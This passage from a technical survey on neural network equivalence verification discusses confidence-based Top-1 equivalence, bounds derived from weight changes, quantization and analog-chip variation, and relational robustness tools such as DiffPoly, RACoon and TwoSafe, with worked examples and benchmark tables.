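while the proof needs m2 ≥ 0. However small c is, the bound falls short by c. It would only be enough if c were 0 or negative, meaning that f2 never reduces the lead.

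Teuber and colleagues explain this with a drawing of the output space. The outputs of f1 for which k is the largest fill an area that ends at the line where k and j tie. Widening this area by the difference bound shows where the outputs of f2 can be, and the widened area crosses the line. A different relaxation would change the shape of the area, but it would still cross. If the outputs of f1 stayed at least 0.6 away from the line, the widened area could stay on the correct side.

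The difference bound could help with Top-1 equivalence in a small region around a clear image, where f1 may have a large lead everywhere, but it didn't in these experiments. Teuber and his co-authors removed 21% or 51% of the weights of digit classifiers, trained them further, and ran VeryDiff with and without the differential zonotope. Adding the differential zonotope raised the number of ε-equivalence proofs from 106 to 484, but lowered the number of Top-1 equivalence proofs from 1,433 to 1,401. The tool also found fewer counterexamples to Top-1 equivalence. Computing the differential zonotope takes time that the tool could have spent on splitting the region.

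### Requiring confidence from the original network

If the user only asks for agreement on inputs where f1 has a lead of at least t, then m2 is at least t − c, and the proof succeeds whenever c is no larger than t. A confidence threshold provides such a lead.

If class k has a probability of at least δ, then e^(z_k) is at least δ times the sum of all the exponentials. Moving e^(z_k) to one side gives

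(1 − δ)·e^(z_k) ≥ δ·(the sum of the other exponentials) ≥ δ·e^(z_j)

for every other class j, because the exponentials are all positive. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

z_k − z_j ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is ln 9 = 2.197. A margin can shrink by at most 2ε, so any ε below 1.098 is enough to prove that f2 chooses the same class wherever f1 is at least 90% confident.

A margin of 2.197 over every other class is necessary for 90% confidence, but not sufficient. With five classes, if the top class leads each of the other four by exactly that much, its probability is 9/(9 + 4), or 69%. The verifier has to prove agreement for such inputs too, although the user didn't ask for it.

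| Confidence δ | Margin it implies | ε must be below | Lowest confidence the condition admits, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | no ε is enough | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 1.098 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 2.297 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 6.907 | 3.453 | 0.996 |

Any proof is still sound, since it covers all the required inputs and some others. But the condition can produce false alarms, in which f2 predicts a different class from f1 but f1's confidence is below the threshold. The condition is exact for two classes, but with 100 classes and δ = 0.9, it admits outputs with a confidence as low as 8%.

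Using confidence this way comes from work on single networks. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) required a network that classifies an input with high confidence to assign the same class to every nearby input. They approximated softmax with a curve of 35 straight segments and allowed for the same error at every threshold. By Teuber and colleagues' formula, this allowance is more than 0.33 for five classes. A check for 90% confidence therefore has to cover outputs down to about 57%, compared with 69% for the simpler condition, which also becomes more accurate as δ approaches 1.

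For f and g, a threshold of 52.5% is enough. It corresponds to a margin of just over 0.1, and the margins of f and g never differ by more than 0.1, so the two are δ-Top-1 equivalent for δ = 0.525, even though they aren't Top-1 equivalent.

### Particle jets at CERN

Teuber and his co-authors tested this property on networks that sort jets of particles into five classes. The first filter at the Large Hadron Collider is custom hardware that has to discard most of the data as it arrives, under strict time limits, so a network running there has to be very small. In 2024, Teuber and his co-authors wrote that such networks could eventually run in this filter. Two years later, Athavale and colleagues described the benchmark as already in use for real-time classification at CERN.

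The researchers trained four original networks, each with 16 inputs. Three had two hidden layers of 20, 40 or 80 neurons, and the fourth had four layers of 20. They removed between 10% and 50% of the neurons from each, then trained the result further, for either a tenth of a pass or one full pass over the data. This produced 40 pruned networks.

They compared each pruned network with its original over five boxes, which extended 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 standard deviations from the average in every input. For each box they tried eight thresholds: 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and so on up to 0.9999999. That made 1,600 questions, each with a 10-minute limit.

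VeryDiff found real counterexamples for 1,427 of them, partly because pruning had badly damaged some of the networks. The originals classified about 75% of test jets correctly, but 17 of the 40 pruned networks were below 60%, and some were below 35%. A counterexample is the right result for networks like these. False alarms were rare. In 62 cases, f1 didn't reach the threshold on the first counterexample, and further search found a real one in 52 of these.

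Of the 173 remaining questions, VeryDiff certified 77 and α,β-CROWN certified 18. On questions both certified, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of about 324. α,β-CROWN certified anything for only 10 of the 40 networks. For seven of these, VeryDiff proved agreement at a lower threshold, which is a stronger result. For the other three, the lowest threshold either tool could certify was 0.9999999, which covers only inputs where f1 is practically certain.

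Tracking differences seems to explain only part of this lead. VeryDiff still certified 73 questions without the differential zonotope, and α,β-CROWN was again limited to a single processor thread. However, the differential zonotope helped at the thresholds that matter most. The seven questions that only the full version certified had thresholds from 0.9 to 0.9999, while the three that only the reduced version certified were all at 0.9999999. On one question at 0.99, the full version was 677 times faster.

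Very high thresholds leave so few inputs to check that the simpler method works well. Near 0.5, the property reduces to ordinary Top-1 equivalence, where difference bounds don't help. Teuber and his co-authors suspect that the benefit is greatest somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, which is also where a guarantee would be most useful.

They saw a similar pattern on networks that distinguish two varieties of rice from seven measurements of each grain. With two classes, softmax causes no false alarms. When they pruned the networks without further training, the differential zonotope increased the number of proofs from 200 to 236. When they also trained the pruned networks for five more passes, it increased the number only from 339 to 347. The speedup was largest for small weight changes, and it was smaller with four hidden layers than with two on both the jet and the rice networks.

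### If the original network is overconfident

A δ-Top-1 certificate relies on f1's confidence, which may be wrong. Suppose f1 assigns 90% confidence to its predictions on a group of inputs but classifies only 60% of them correctly. The certificate then guarantees that f2 predicts the same class as f1 on every input in the group, including the 40% that f1 misclassifies.

If a network's confidence is too low, few inputs reach the threshold δ. For example, the classifier built from f is at most 87.5% confident on the unit square. At δ = 0.9 the certificate would cover no inputs, so even a network that always chooses A would count as equivalent to f.

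Teuber and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of confidence-based properties, but they trust the original network, including its confidence, because the user has validated it. They also point to research on calibration, which aims to make a network's confidence match how often it is right.

The first reply depends on what the validation measured, since someone who measured how often f1 is right has not necessarily checked its confidence. Calibration is a better reply, and the existing certificate often still applies afterwards. A common method divides all the logits by one constant. For an overconfident network the constant is above 1, which lowers the confidence on every input but never changes the class. Any input that still reaches 90% after calibration also reached it before, so the old certificate covers it. Overconfidence of this kind makes the property harder to prove, because it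 has to hold for more inputs, but it doesn't exclude any input that should be covered.

Uneven errors in confidence are more serious. If f1 has low confidence on a rare type of jet that it usually classifies correctly, the certificate leaves those jets out, and dividing by a constant can't fix that. Calibration is also measured as an average over many inputs, so a well-calibrated network's confidence can still be wrong for a particular input.

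δ-Top-1 equivalence is also hard to apply once f2 has replaced f1, because users see only the confidence of f2 and can't tell whether f1 would have reached the threshold. They would have to swap the two networks and prove the property again, relying on the confidence of f2, which nobody has validated yet. An ε-bound works in both directions, so wherever the margin of f2 exceeds 2ε, f1 would have chosen the same class.

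In some systems, a weaker guarantee is enough. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues proposed a property for single networks that counts a change of class as a violation only if both answers have high confidence. In their example, a network is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, and a few altered pixels make it 60% confident that it shows a cat. If the system rejects every answer below 80%, or sends it to a person, the second answer does no harm. The same idea would allow a larger gap between two networks. For them to choose different classes with 90% confidence each, a class's lead of 2.197 in the first network would have to become a deficit of 2.197 in the second. Any ε below 2.197 rules this out, and that limit is twice the previous one.

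### Small regions and large ones

The choice of region matters as much as the choice of property. Many comparisons of classifiers use small boxes around known inputs, such as all images within 3 grey levels of a particular digit. In such a box, f1 often has a clear top class, tools can handle fairly wide networks, and a counterexample still looks like a real image. But a guarantee around one input doesn't extend to any other, as Athavale and colleagues noted in 2024 about single networks.

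A box that covers much of the domain avoids this problem, but Top-1 equivalence almost never holds there. Pruning moves the boundary between two classes at least slightly, and the networks disagree on the strip between the old boundary and the new one. The confidence threshold excludes inputs near the old boundary. At the boundary, the two highest logits are equal, so the confidence can't exceed 50%. An overconfident network may reach 90% a very short distance away, so the threshold excludes less of the strip.

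Even a large box can contain few real inputs. If the 16 measurements of a jet were independent and normally distributed, the box of one standard deviation would contain only 0.2% of all jets, the box of two 47%, and the box of three 96%. Real measurements are correlated, so the actual shares are probably higher. The largest boxes also include combinations of measurements that never occur in a collision, but a disagreement there still counts as a counterexample. The confidence threshold doesn't reliably filter out these counterexamples, because ReLU networks can be very confident far from their training data. For example, at (10, 0), well outside the unit square, f would choose A with a confidence above 99.99999%.

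Large regions also limit the size of the networks. The jet classifiers have between 40 and 160 hidden neurons, while the digit classifiers that VeryDiff compared in small boxes have up to several thousand. By 2026, Athavale and her co-authors had reached 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs when comparing a single network with itself at nearby inputs.

If VeryDiff runs out of time on a large box, however, the pieces it has already proved remain certified. On one pair of jet networks at δ = 0.9, the version without the differential zonotope had certified 19% of the box when it reached the 10-minute limit. The full version completed the proof in 300 seconds.

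## Bounds computed from the change in the weights

The differential tools track every neuron through both networks. Another method takes much less computation and needs only three numbers per layer: how much the weights changed, how large the layer's input can be, and how much the later layers can magnify a change. It also works when the second network's exact weights are unknown, as long as there is a limit on how far they can be from the first network's.

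### Swapping one layer at a time

Two networks, f1 and f2, have L layers each and share the same biases. Their weight matrices are W_1, ..., W_L and V_1, ..., V_L, respectively. Replacing f1's layers with f2's one at a time, starting at the input, turns f1 into f2. The gap between f1 and f2 is at most the sum of the gaps that these replacements create.

At step k, the layers before k already belong to f2, so layer k receives the same activations, y_(k−1), before and after the swap. Its result changes by (W_k − V_k)·y_(k−1), and the ReLU can't make this change larger. The later layers still belong to f1. Each can magnify a distance by at most the norm of its matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Adding up the steps gives the telescoping inequality:

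‖f1(x) − f2(x)‖ ≤ the sum over all k of ‖W_k − V_k‖ · ‖y_(k−1)‖ · ‖W_(k+1)‖ · ... · ‖W_L‖.

f and g differ in only one first-layer weight, by 0.1, so the weight change has norm 0.1. The longest input in the unit square is (1, 1), with length √2. The last layer sums the outputs of two neurons and has norm √2. The bound is therefore 0.1 × √2 × √2 = 0.2, twice the true maximum difference of 0.1.

The bound is loose because each norm allows for the worst direction. Here, the changed weight multiplies only x1, which never exceeds 1, and affects only one hidden neuron, whose change the last layer does not magnify. Still, like the layer-by-layer bound, the bound shrinks in proportion to the weight change. When the changed weight in g is 0.999, the bound is 0.002.

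Depth is a bigger problem. Suppose ten layers each change by a matrix of norm 0.01, the constants are 0, and the input has length 1. If every layer in both networks has a norm of at most 1, each step contributes at most 0.01 and the bound is 0.1. If the norms can be as large as 2, each step contributes up to 0.01 × 2^9 = 5.12, because each of the other nine layers can double either the change or the activations it acts on. The bound is then 51.2. With thirty such layers, it would be about 161 million.

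These figures are less absurd relative to the largest output the norms allow. Ten layers of norm 2 allow an output of up to 2^10 = 1,024, and 51.2 is 5% of that. But a real network's outputs are usually far below this limit, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

### The smallest change that can alter a prediction

We can also turn the question around and ask how far the weights must move before a classifier changes its answer. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, analysed how weight changes affect the margin between two classes, and used the result to design a training loss. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give a general lower limit for one fixed input. If the network's margin there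 is γ, any weight change Δθ that alters the class must satisfy

γ ≤ √2 · L_θ · ‖Δθ‖,

where L_θ is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its weights at that input. With a margin of 2 and L_θ = 10, the weights have to move by at least 0.14 in total. Evans and Tanner estimate L_θ for trained networks. If the estimate is too low, the threshold is too high, so a certificate needs a proven upper limit on L_θ.

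For the last layer, the smallest weight change that produces a required change in the output is exactly the output change divided by the length of the vector of incoming activations. At (1, 0), both hidden neurons of f output 1, so that length is √2. Lowering the output from 2 to 1.95 takes a weight change of at least 0.05/√2 ≈ 0.035, and reducing both weights from 1 to 0.975 achieves this minimum. For earlier layers, the formula is exact only if the rest of the network is locally invertible. ReLU layers often aren't, and then the formula gives a weight change that is sufficient to alter the output, but a smaller one may also be sufficient.

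Evans and Tanner also analyze compressing the last layer by reducing its rank. The singular value decomposition writes the layer's weight matrix as a sum of simple terms with sizes σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ ..., and the compression keeps only the first k. For given incoming activations z, they calculate exactly how much the dropped terms change the lead of one class over another. Since no dropped term is larger than σ_(k+1), the lead changes by at most √2 · σ_(k+1) · ‖z‖. If a verifier can bound ‖z‖ over a whole region of inputs, this also bounds the change in the lead throughout that region. For example, if σ_(k+1) = 0.1 and ‖z‖ is at most 5, the predicted class can't change wherever it leads every other class by more than 0.71.

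### Tighter limits on magnification

Multiplying norms overstates how much a stack of layers can magnify a change. For example, one layer might double its first input and halve its second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4, but the two layers together never magnify a change. If the ten layers above alternated in this way, using the true magnification factors would lower the bound from 51.2 to about 0.2.

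LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, looks for the smallest constant L for which

L²·‖x − x'‖² − ‖f(x) − f(x')‖²

is provably never negative. It uses the fact that two inputs a and a' to a ReLU, with outputs r and r', always satisfy

(r − r')·((a − a') − (r − r')) ≥ 0.

This is the differential tools' ReLU rule, written as a product. LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative number and subtracts the results from the expression above. If the remaining quadratic can't be negative, L is a valid Lipschitz constant. Finding the best multipliers is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle. For the doubling and halving layers, the method gives exactly 1. It can't improve the bound for f and g, because only one layer follows the changed weight.

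*Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (Li, Drummond and Duncan, 2020) applies the same technique directly to a pair of networks. Its program bounds the worst-case gap between a network and its compressed version over a set of inputs, using inequalities that can involve neurons from both networks. The program handles sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU, and assumes that no number becomes too large for the compressed format.

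The main obstacle is the time and memory required. Li, Drummond and Duncan report that programs of this kind need time proportional to the sixth power of the number of neurons and memory proportional to the fourth, so ten times as many neurons take a million times as long. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) reports that the method handled only networks with one input, one output and at most four hidden layers of ten neurons.

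Developers can instead keep the norms small during training, for example by dividing each matrix by its norm whenever the norm exceeds 1. The telescoping bound is then close to the sum of the weight changes times the length of the input, however deep the network is. But such a network's outputs can't change by more than its inputs do, so it may be unable to separate similar inputs with a large margin.

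### Certifying every network in a family

A bound that depends only on the size of the weight change covers every network within that distance of the original. This is useful if the replacement doesn't exist yet, or if a factory will make thousands of slightly different copies.

In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) let every weight in a layer change by up to ε and check whether a classifier's answer on one fixed input can change. Because the input is fixed, the activations entering the first changed layer are known exactly, so each neuron's input there can change by at most ε times the sum of those activations' absolute values. From there, the method bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines and carries the bounds to the output, as CROWN does. It then searches for the largest ε at which the bounds guarantee that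 the correct class still scores highest. If several layers change at once, the method combines these linear bounds with interval bounds.

These are the results for the last four layers of a ten-layer digit classifier, next to the weight changes that an attack used to make the network misclassify chosen images:

| Layer | Certified change per weight | Largest change in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |
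| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |

Because both columns fall, Weng and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable. But the certified change falls by a factor of about 4,000 and the attack's by a factor of less than two, so looser bounds probably explain most of the fall in the certified change. For weights between −1 and 1, a tolerance of 0.000002 would require about 19 bits per weight, while about 7 bits would be enough for the last layer.

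Weng and her co-authors also used these tolerances to guide compression. They required the rounded weights to stay within the median tolerance for a set of training images, and found that accuracy improved by around 10% on an eight-layer classifier of house numbers. Staying within the median doesn't certify the rounded network, since half the images have a smaller tolerance.

General verifiers can treat weights this way too. Xu, Shi and Zhang (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended CROWN to arbitrary computational graphs. In such a graph, a weight is just another number that enters the calculation, so the verifier can put a range around it as well as around the input. The additional difficulty is that a layer then multiplies two uncertain numbers, a weight w and an activation y. If their lower limits are w0 and y0, then (w − w0)·(y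 − y0) can't be negative, which gives the linear bound

w·y ≥ w0·y + y0·w − w0·y0.

Similar inequalities give an upper bound. Each one adds some looseness, which a pair with known weights avoids.

Even an exact bound for a family of networks can be larger than the exact bound for one known pair. If each of the six weights in f may move by up to 0.1, the family includes g, whose largest gap from f is 0.1, and also a network that outputs 2.64 at (1, 1), where f outputs 2. Any certified bound for the family must therefore be at least 0.64.

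Bounding a whole family of networks, rather than a single known replacement, loosens the bound more as the layers get wider. For example, if a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and each weight may move by up to 0.001, its weighted sum can change by as much as 1. In a single known replacement with errors spread evenly between −0.001 and 0.001, many of the errors cancel, and the change is typically about 0.02. A verifier that has to cover all inputs between 0 and 1 would get about 0.25 for that replacement, because some inputs select mainly the positive errors.

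### Manufacturing variation in analog chips

Analog neural networks form families like this. In these networks, electric currents represent the numbers, and transistors multiply and add them. Because manufacturing varies slightly, two chips programmed with the same weights compute slightly different functions. Engineers usually check a design by simulating many random variations of the circuit, which can take a day for one small network.

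Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) verify such a design over a range of manufacturing conditions. Their transistor model has more than 50 parameters, but two of them explain most of the variation. For each of the 64 weight values that the chip can store, they model the actual weight as a cubic polynomial in these two parameters, plus a small error term. Since all the weights on a chip depend on the same two parameters, the set of possible networks is much smaller than it would be if each weight could vary independently within its own range.

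To keep these connections, the verifier uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products and powers of symbols as well as sums. On one example, this proved the correct class, while ordinary zonotopes were too loose to do so. For a convolutional digit classifier, the verifier took 3.4 seconds per input, compared with more than 23 hours for 1,000 simulations. Fitting the formulas takes another 12 minutes, but is done only once for each circuit design.

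The verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that every chip in the chosen range classifies correctly. On these inputs, any two chips in the range also agree with each other. The range extends one, two or three standard deviations (σ) from the normal value of each parameter:

| Network | Without variation | 1σ | 2σ | 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris flowers | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
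| Digits, fully connected | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| Digits, convolutional | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues conclude that about 95% of chips are usable, because the accuracy at 2σ remains competitive. This conclusion is convincing for the first network but not for the last. If the two parameters vary independently, only about 91% of chips have both within 2σ. The guarantee also depends on the fitted formulas, and the computed ranges contain only about 98% to 99.5% of the simulated outputs. The model doesn't yet include differences between transistors on the same chip.

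### What rounding does to the output

Quantization with F binary digits after the point rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 2^(−F). The error is at most half a step, 2^(−F−1), unless the number is outside the format's range and is cut off at the limit. With two digits, the step is 0.25 and the error is at most 0.125. The weight 0.9 in g becomes 1 and the other weights don't change, so f is the quantized version of g.

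Once a developer has rounded the weights, the rounding errors are known, and tools such as ReluDiff can compare the two networks directly. But many chips also round the activations, and those errors depend on the input. If f rounds both hidden neurons to multiples of 0.25, each can be off by 0.125, and the last layer adds them, so the output can be off by up to 0.25. The difference between this version of f and the original g then lies in [−0.25, 0.35]. The difference reaches the upper limit if halves round up, because at (1, 0.125) the rounded network gives 2.25 and g gives 1.9.

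QEBVerif, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, handles networks with rounded weights and activations. It bounds the difference between corresponding neurons layer by layer, much as ReluDiff does, and widens the range at every hidden neuron by half a rounding step in each direction. It must also model the upper limit of the number format, which caps the output of each ReLU and raises the number of cases for each pair of neurons from 9 to 18.

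In a small example from the paper, rounding the activations accounts for 76% of the width of the first hidden neuron's difference range. Over a smaller region in the same example, the true maximum error is 0.044 if only the weights are rounded and 0.067 if everything is.

If the layer-by-layer bound is too loose, QEBVerif passes the question to an exact MILP solver, along with the difference ranges it has already computed. The solver makes the tool complete. Zhang and his co-authors tested 2,700 questions on an ACAS Xu network and four digit classifiers, with 4 to 10 bits per number and a limit of one hour per question. The layer-by-layer analysis alone proved 60% of them. Adding the solver raised the share of settled questions to 86%, and passing on the difference ranges raised it to 89%.

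They also tested the analysis without the solver, including on a larger digit classifier. Each network below had 150 questions, with every pixel allowed to change by 3 grey levels and tolerances from 1 to 8 on the score of the predicted class. These are the numbers of proofs:

| Hidden layers | Subtracting output ranges, 8 bits | QEBVerif, 4 bits | QEBVerif, 6 bits | QEBVerif, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
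| 1 × 100 | 64 | 88 | 130 | 136 |
| 2 × 100 | 0 | 49 | 88 | 108 |
| 3 × 100 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 86 |
| 2 × 512 | 1 | 35 | 102 | 128 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

Depth reduces the number of proofs more than width does. The results for the largest network also give little information about its accuracy, which is 97.7% with 4 bits and 98.0% without rounding.

Very coarse rounding can make QEBVerif's tighter method worse than simple subtraction. For small regions on a 4-bit ACAS Xu network, subtraction proved the error bound in 15 of 25 cases and the tighter method in none. In the analysis, rounding errors grow from layer to layer, while the actual quantized activations can't exceed the limit of their format. With 10 bits, the tighter method proved the bound in all 25 cases and subtraction in none.

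Teuber and colleagues point out that QEBVerif is tailored to quantized networks and doesn't directly apply to the other kinds they compared, such as pruned ones.

### Quantized transformers

The methods developers use to quantize language models have only partial guarantees. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) proves error bounds for OPTQ and Qronos, two algorithms designed to round a layer's weights while preserving its outputs on a set of calibration inputs. The bounds cover one layer at a time and hold on the calibration data. They can extend to simple feed-forward networks, but the paper leaves transformer layers to future work and describes guarantees for performance on actual tasks as an open problem.

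*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) derives error limits for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The difficult component is the attention head, which computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position in the text. The score for a query and a key is their dot product divided by the square root of their dimension. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these attention weights.

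Suppose that the query, key and value vectors have dimension 64, length at most 10 in both versions of the network, and quantization error at most 0.1. Each score then changes by at most (10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.1)/8 = 0.25. The softmax weights change by at most 0.25 in total, which moves the average of the values by at most 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. The errors in the values themselves add at most 0.1. The output therefore changes by at most 2.6, or 26% of its maximum length, when the error in each vector is at most 1% of that vector's maximum length. This bound is sound only if the length limits hold for every permitted input.

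Measured errors are much smaller than these worst cases suggest. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports an average relative error of about 24.5% at the final hidden state of language models with 4-bit weights. This error, after all the layers, is slightly less than the worst case for the single attention head above. Most of it is a change in the vector's direction rather than its length. If the length stayed the same, a 24.5% error would correspond to a turn of about 14 degrees.

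## Using robustness certificates to compare models

The methods so far compare two networks at the same input, while robustness verification compares one network with itself at two nearby inputs. Both tasks are special cases of bounding f(x) − g(x'), where x and x' are at most a distance r apart, with r = 0 in the first and g = f in the second. Certificates and methods from one field can therefore often be adapted to the other.

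### Combining the two bounds

The triangle inequality connects the two tasks:

‖f(x) − g(x')‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ + ‖f(x') − g(x')‖.

The first term on the right measures the robustness of f, and the second is the gap between f and g at a shared input. Suppose x and x' lie in the unit square and differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Since f is x1 plus the larger of x1 and x2, its output changes by at most 0.2. The gap at a shared input is at most 0.1, so f(x) and g(x') differ by at most 0.3. The true maximum difference is 0.29, reached at x = (1, 0) and x' = (0.9, 0).

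A bound like this is useful when the replacement receives slightly different input from the original, perhaps because it uses a different sensor. It also applies to controllers that have already steered a system into slightly different states.

For classifiers, the earlier result about margins extends a robustness certificate from f to g. If one class leads every other class in f by at least m throughout a region, and each logit of g is within ε of f's there, that class leads in g by at least m − 2ε. When m is larger than 2ε, this proves that g predicts that class throughout the region, without running a robustness verifier on g.

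We can try this on the small pair by giving class B a fixed logit of 1.5 and taking the box with x1 in [0.85, 0.95] and x2 in [0.1, 0.3]. In this box f = 2·x1, so class A leads by at least 0.2. The outputs of f and g differ by at most ε = 0.095, so A leads in g by at least 0.2 − 2ε = 0.01. Since the logit for B is the same in both networks, we only need to subtract ε once, which raises the bound to 0.105. The true minimum lead in g is 0.115.

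The saved certificate may not include a useful m, because a branch-and-bound verifier closes a case as soon as its lower bound on the margin is above 0. The margin it has proved may therefore be tiny. Developers who expect to compress a model later could ask for a proof of a larger margin from the start. This takes more splitting, but the certificate also covers every later version within half that margin.

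The transfer saves time only if bounding the difference is faster than verifying g directly. It saves the most time when one difference bound covers the regions of many certificates, but that bound must hold over a large input region, where the differential tools perform worst. If m is smaller than 2ε, g may still be robust, but the developer has to verify it separately.

### Tracking two runs of one network

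The problem with the difference network also arises when a verifier compares two runs of one network. If the verifier relaxes each run separately, the relaxation errors don't cancel, even though the two inputs are almost the same.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published interleaving twin-network encoding, a method that gives a MILP solver two copies of a network, with extra variables for the difference between each neuron and its twin. The solver looks for the largest output change that a small input change can cause anywhere in the input space. The method relaxes many of the ReLUs to keep the problem manageable.

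Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2024), in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, apply difference tracking to attacks that add the same perturbation to many inputs. They consider these attacks more realistic because an attacker often can't see each input in advance. Their tool, RaVeN, proves a lower bound on how many images in a set the network still classifies correctly under such an attack.

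RaVeN's bounding method, DiffPoly, stores linear upper and lower bounds for each neuron in both runs and for the difference between them. At a ReLU, it can bound the difference by subtracting the bounds for the two runs or by using the differential rules described earlier, and it keeps whichever gives the tighter range. At one neuron in an example from the paper, subtraction gives an upper limit of 20.6 and the differential rule gives 6.

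The same example has two inputs, and the claim is that no shared perturbation makes the network misclassify both. To prove it, a verifier has to show that the larger of the two margins never falls below 0:

| What the verifier uses | Lower limit on the larger margin |
|---|---|
| Each run separately | −13.25 |
| The link between the two inputs | −5.31 |
| Linear constraints at every layer as well | −1.56 |
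| Bounds on the difference at every layer as well | 0 |

Only the last version proves the claim. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar effect on a small CIFAR-10 classifier with perturbations of up to 8/255. RaVeN certified a worst-case accuracy of 37% with the difference bounds and 15% without them. α,β-CROWN, which checked each image separately, certified 16% and took nearly five times as long.

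DiffPoly can't compare two different networks as it stands. Its rule for affine layers is

new difference = W·d,

which is the rule from differential verification with W1 = W2 and b1 = b2. If a user applied it to f and g at a shared input, d would start at 0 and remain 0 at every layer, and the tool would wrongly certify that the networks are identical. The missing term is (W1 − W2)·y. DiffPoly already has bounds on y, and its ReLU rules don't depend on the weights, so the repair looks simple. Banerjee and colleagues mention pairs of different networks as a possible extension, but leave it to future work.

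### Choosing slopes for several runs together

*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) presents RACoon, which computes a linear lower bound for the margin in each run, then adjusts the ReLU slopes of all the runs together. It doesn't track differences between neurons.

Suppose the shared perturbation is a single number t between −1 and 1, and the margins in two runs are at least 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t. Each bound can fall to −0.5, so a verifier that checks each run separately can't rule out a mistake in either. But the average of the two bounds is always 0.5, so at least one margin is positive for every t, and no perturbation can make both runs fail.

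In general, RACoon gives the runs non-negative weights λ1, λ2 and so on that add up to 1. If run i has the lower bound a_i + L_i·t, where t is now a list of input changes of at most r each, the lowest possible weighted average is

the sum over i of λ_i·a_i − r · (the sum over all input coordinates of |the sum over i of λ_i·L_i|).

If this number is at least 0, no perturbation makes every run fail. The tool uses gradient ascent to search for weights and slopes that make coefficients with opposite signs cancel inside the absolute value. Every setting it tries gives a sound bound.

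On one CIFAR-10 classifier with perturbations of up to 6/255, RACoon certified a worst-case accuracy of 39% over sets of ten images, taking 6.8 seconds per set. An earlier method that linked only the inputs certified 17%, no more than checking the images separately. RACoon's gains on the other CIFAR-10 networks ranged from 3 to 21 percentage points. Banerjee and Singh report that RACoon does not scale to networks trained on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

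Unlike DiffPoly's affine rule, this formula would also hold if each run used a different network, although Banerjee and Singh haven't tested that. One could use it to prove that no small perturbation makes an original model and its replacement both misclassify an image. This guarantee would help a system that runs both models and raises an alarm when they disagree, but it wouldn't bound the difference between their scores.

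### TwoSafe: differential zonotopes with two inputs

In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues adapted VeryDiff's differential zonotopes to a single network with two inputs. Their tool, TwoSafe, checks global robustness, which has to hold for every pair of nearby inputs in a large region rather than only around one known input.

The difficult step is describing the two inputs with symbols. Take one coordinate in [0, 1], with x and x' at most 0.1 apart. Athavale and her co-authors show why the obvious choices fail:

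- If both inputs use exactly the same symbols, x and x' are always equal, and the tool misses every pair it is supposed to check.
- If they use unrelated symbols, the tool no longer knows that x and x' are close, or loses the link between the difference and the inputs themselves. Either way, the bounds become loose.
- If x' has the symbols of x plus one more for the perturbation, it can range from −0.1 to 1.1. The tool may then report a violation at an input outside the region.

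TwoSafe splits the perturbation equally between the two inputs:

x = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e2

x' = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e3

x − x' = 0.05·e2 − 0.05·e3.

The shared symbol e1 moves both inputs together, and each input can then move a little on its own. Athavale and her co-authors named the resulting set a differential halo zonotope, after the halo of reachable points around each shared position. It covers exactly the pairs in [0, 1] that are at most 0.1 apart. They checked the proof of this with Isabelle, a proof-verification program.

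Subtracting the ordinary zonotopes for the two runs bounds |f(x) − f(x')| by 0.7. The differential zonotope lowers the bound to 0.3, and the true maximum is 0.2.

The affine rule in TwoSafe still has the term for different weights, so in principle the same encoding can bound f(x) − g(x') directly, although Athavale and her co-authors tested only single networks. For the small pair, the direct bound is 0.37, compared with 0.4 from adding the separate zonotope bounds for the robustness of f (0.3) and the gap between f and g (0.1).

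When TwoSafe splits a problem, it splits the range of a symbol. Splitting e1 produces the overlapping intervals [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1], and every allowed pair of inputs is in at least one of them. If it cut [0, 1] at 0.5 for both inputs, neither half would contain the pair 0.49 and 0.51, so TwoSafe would miss a violation there.

### What TwoSafe proved

No useful classifier assigns the same class to both inputs in every nearby pair, because some pairs lie on opposite sides of a class boundary. TwoSafe therefore checks the two confidence-based properties mentioned earlier. The asymmetric property from 2024 applies a confidence threshold τ only at x, while the symmetric property from 2026 applies it at both inputs.

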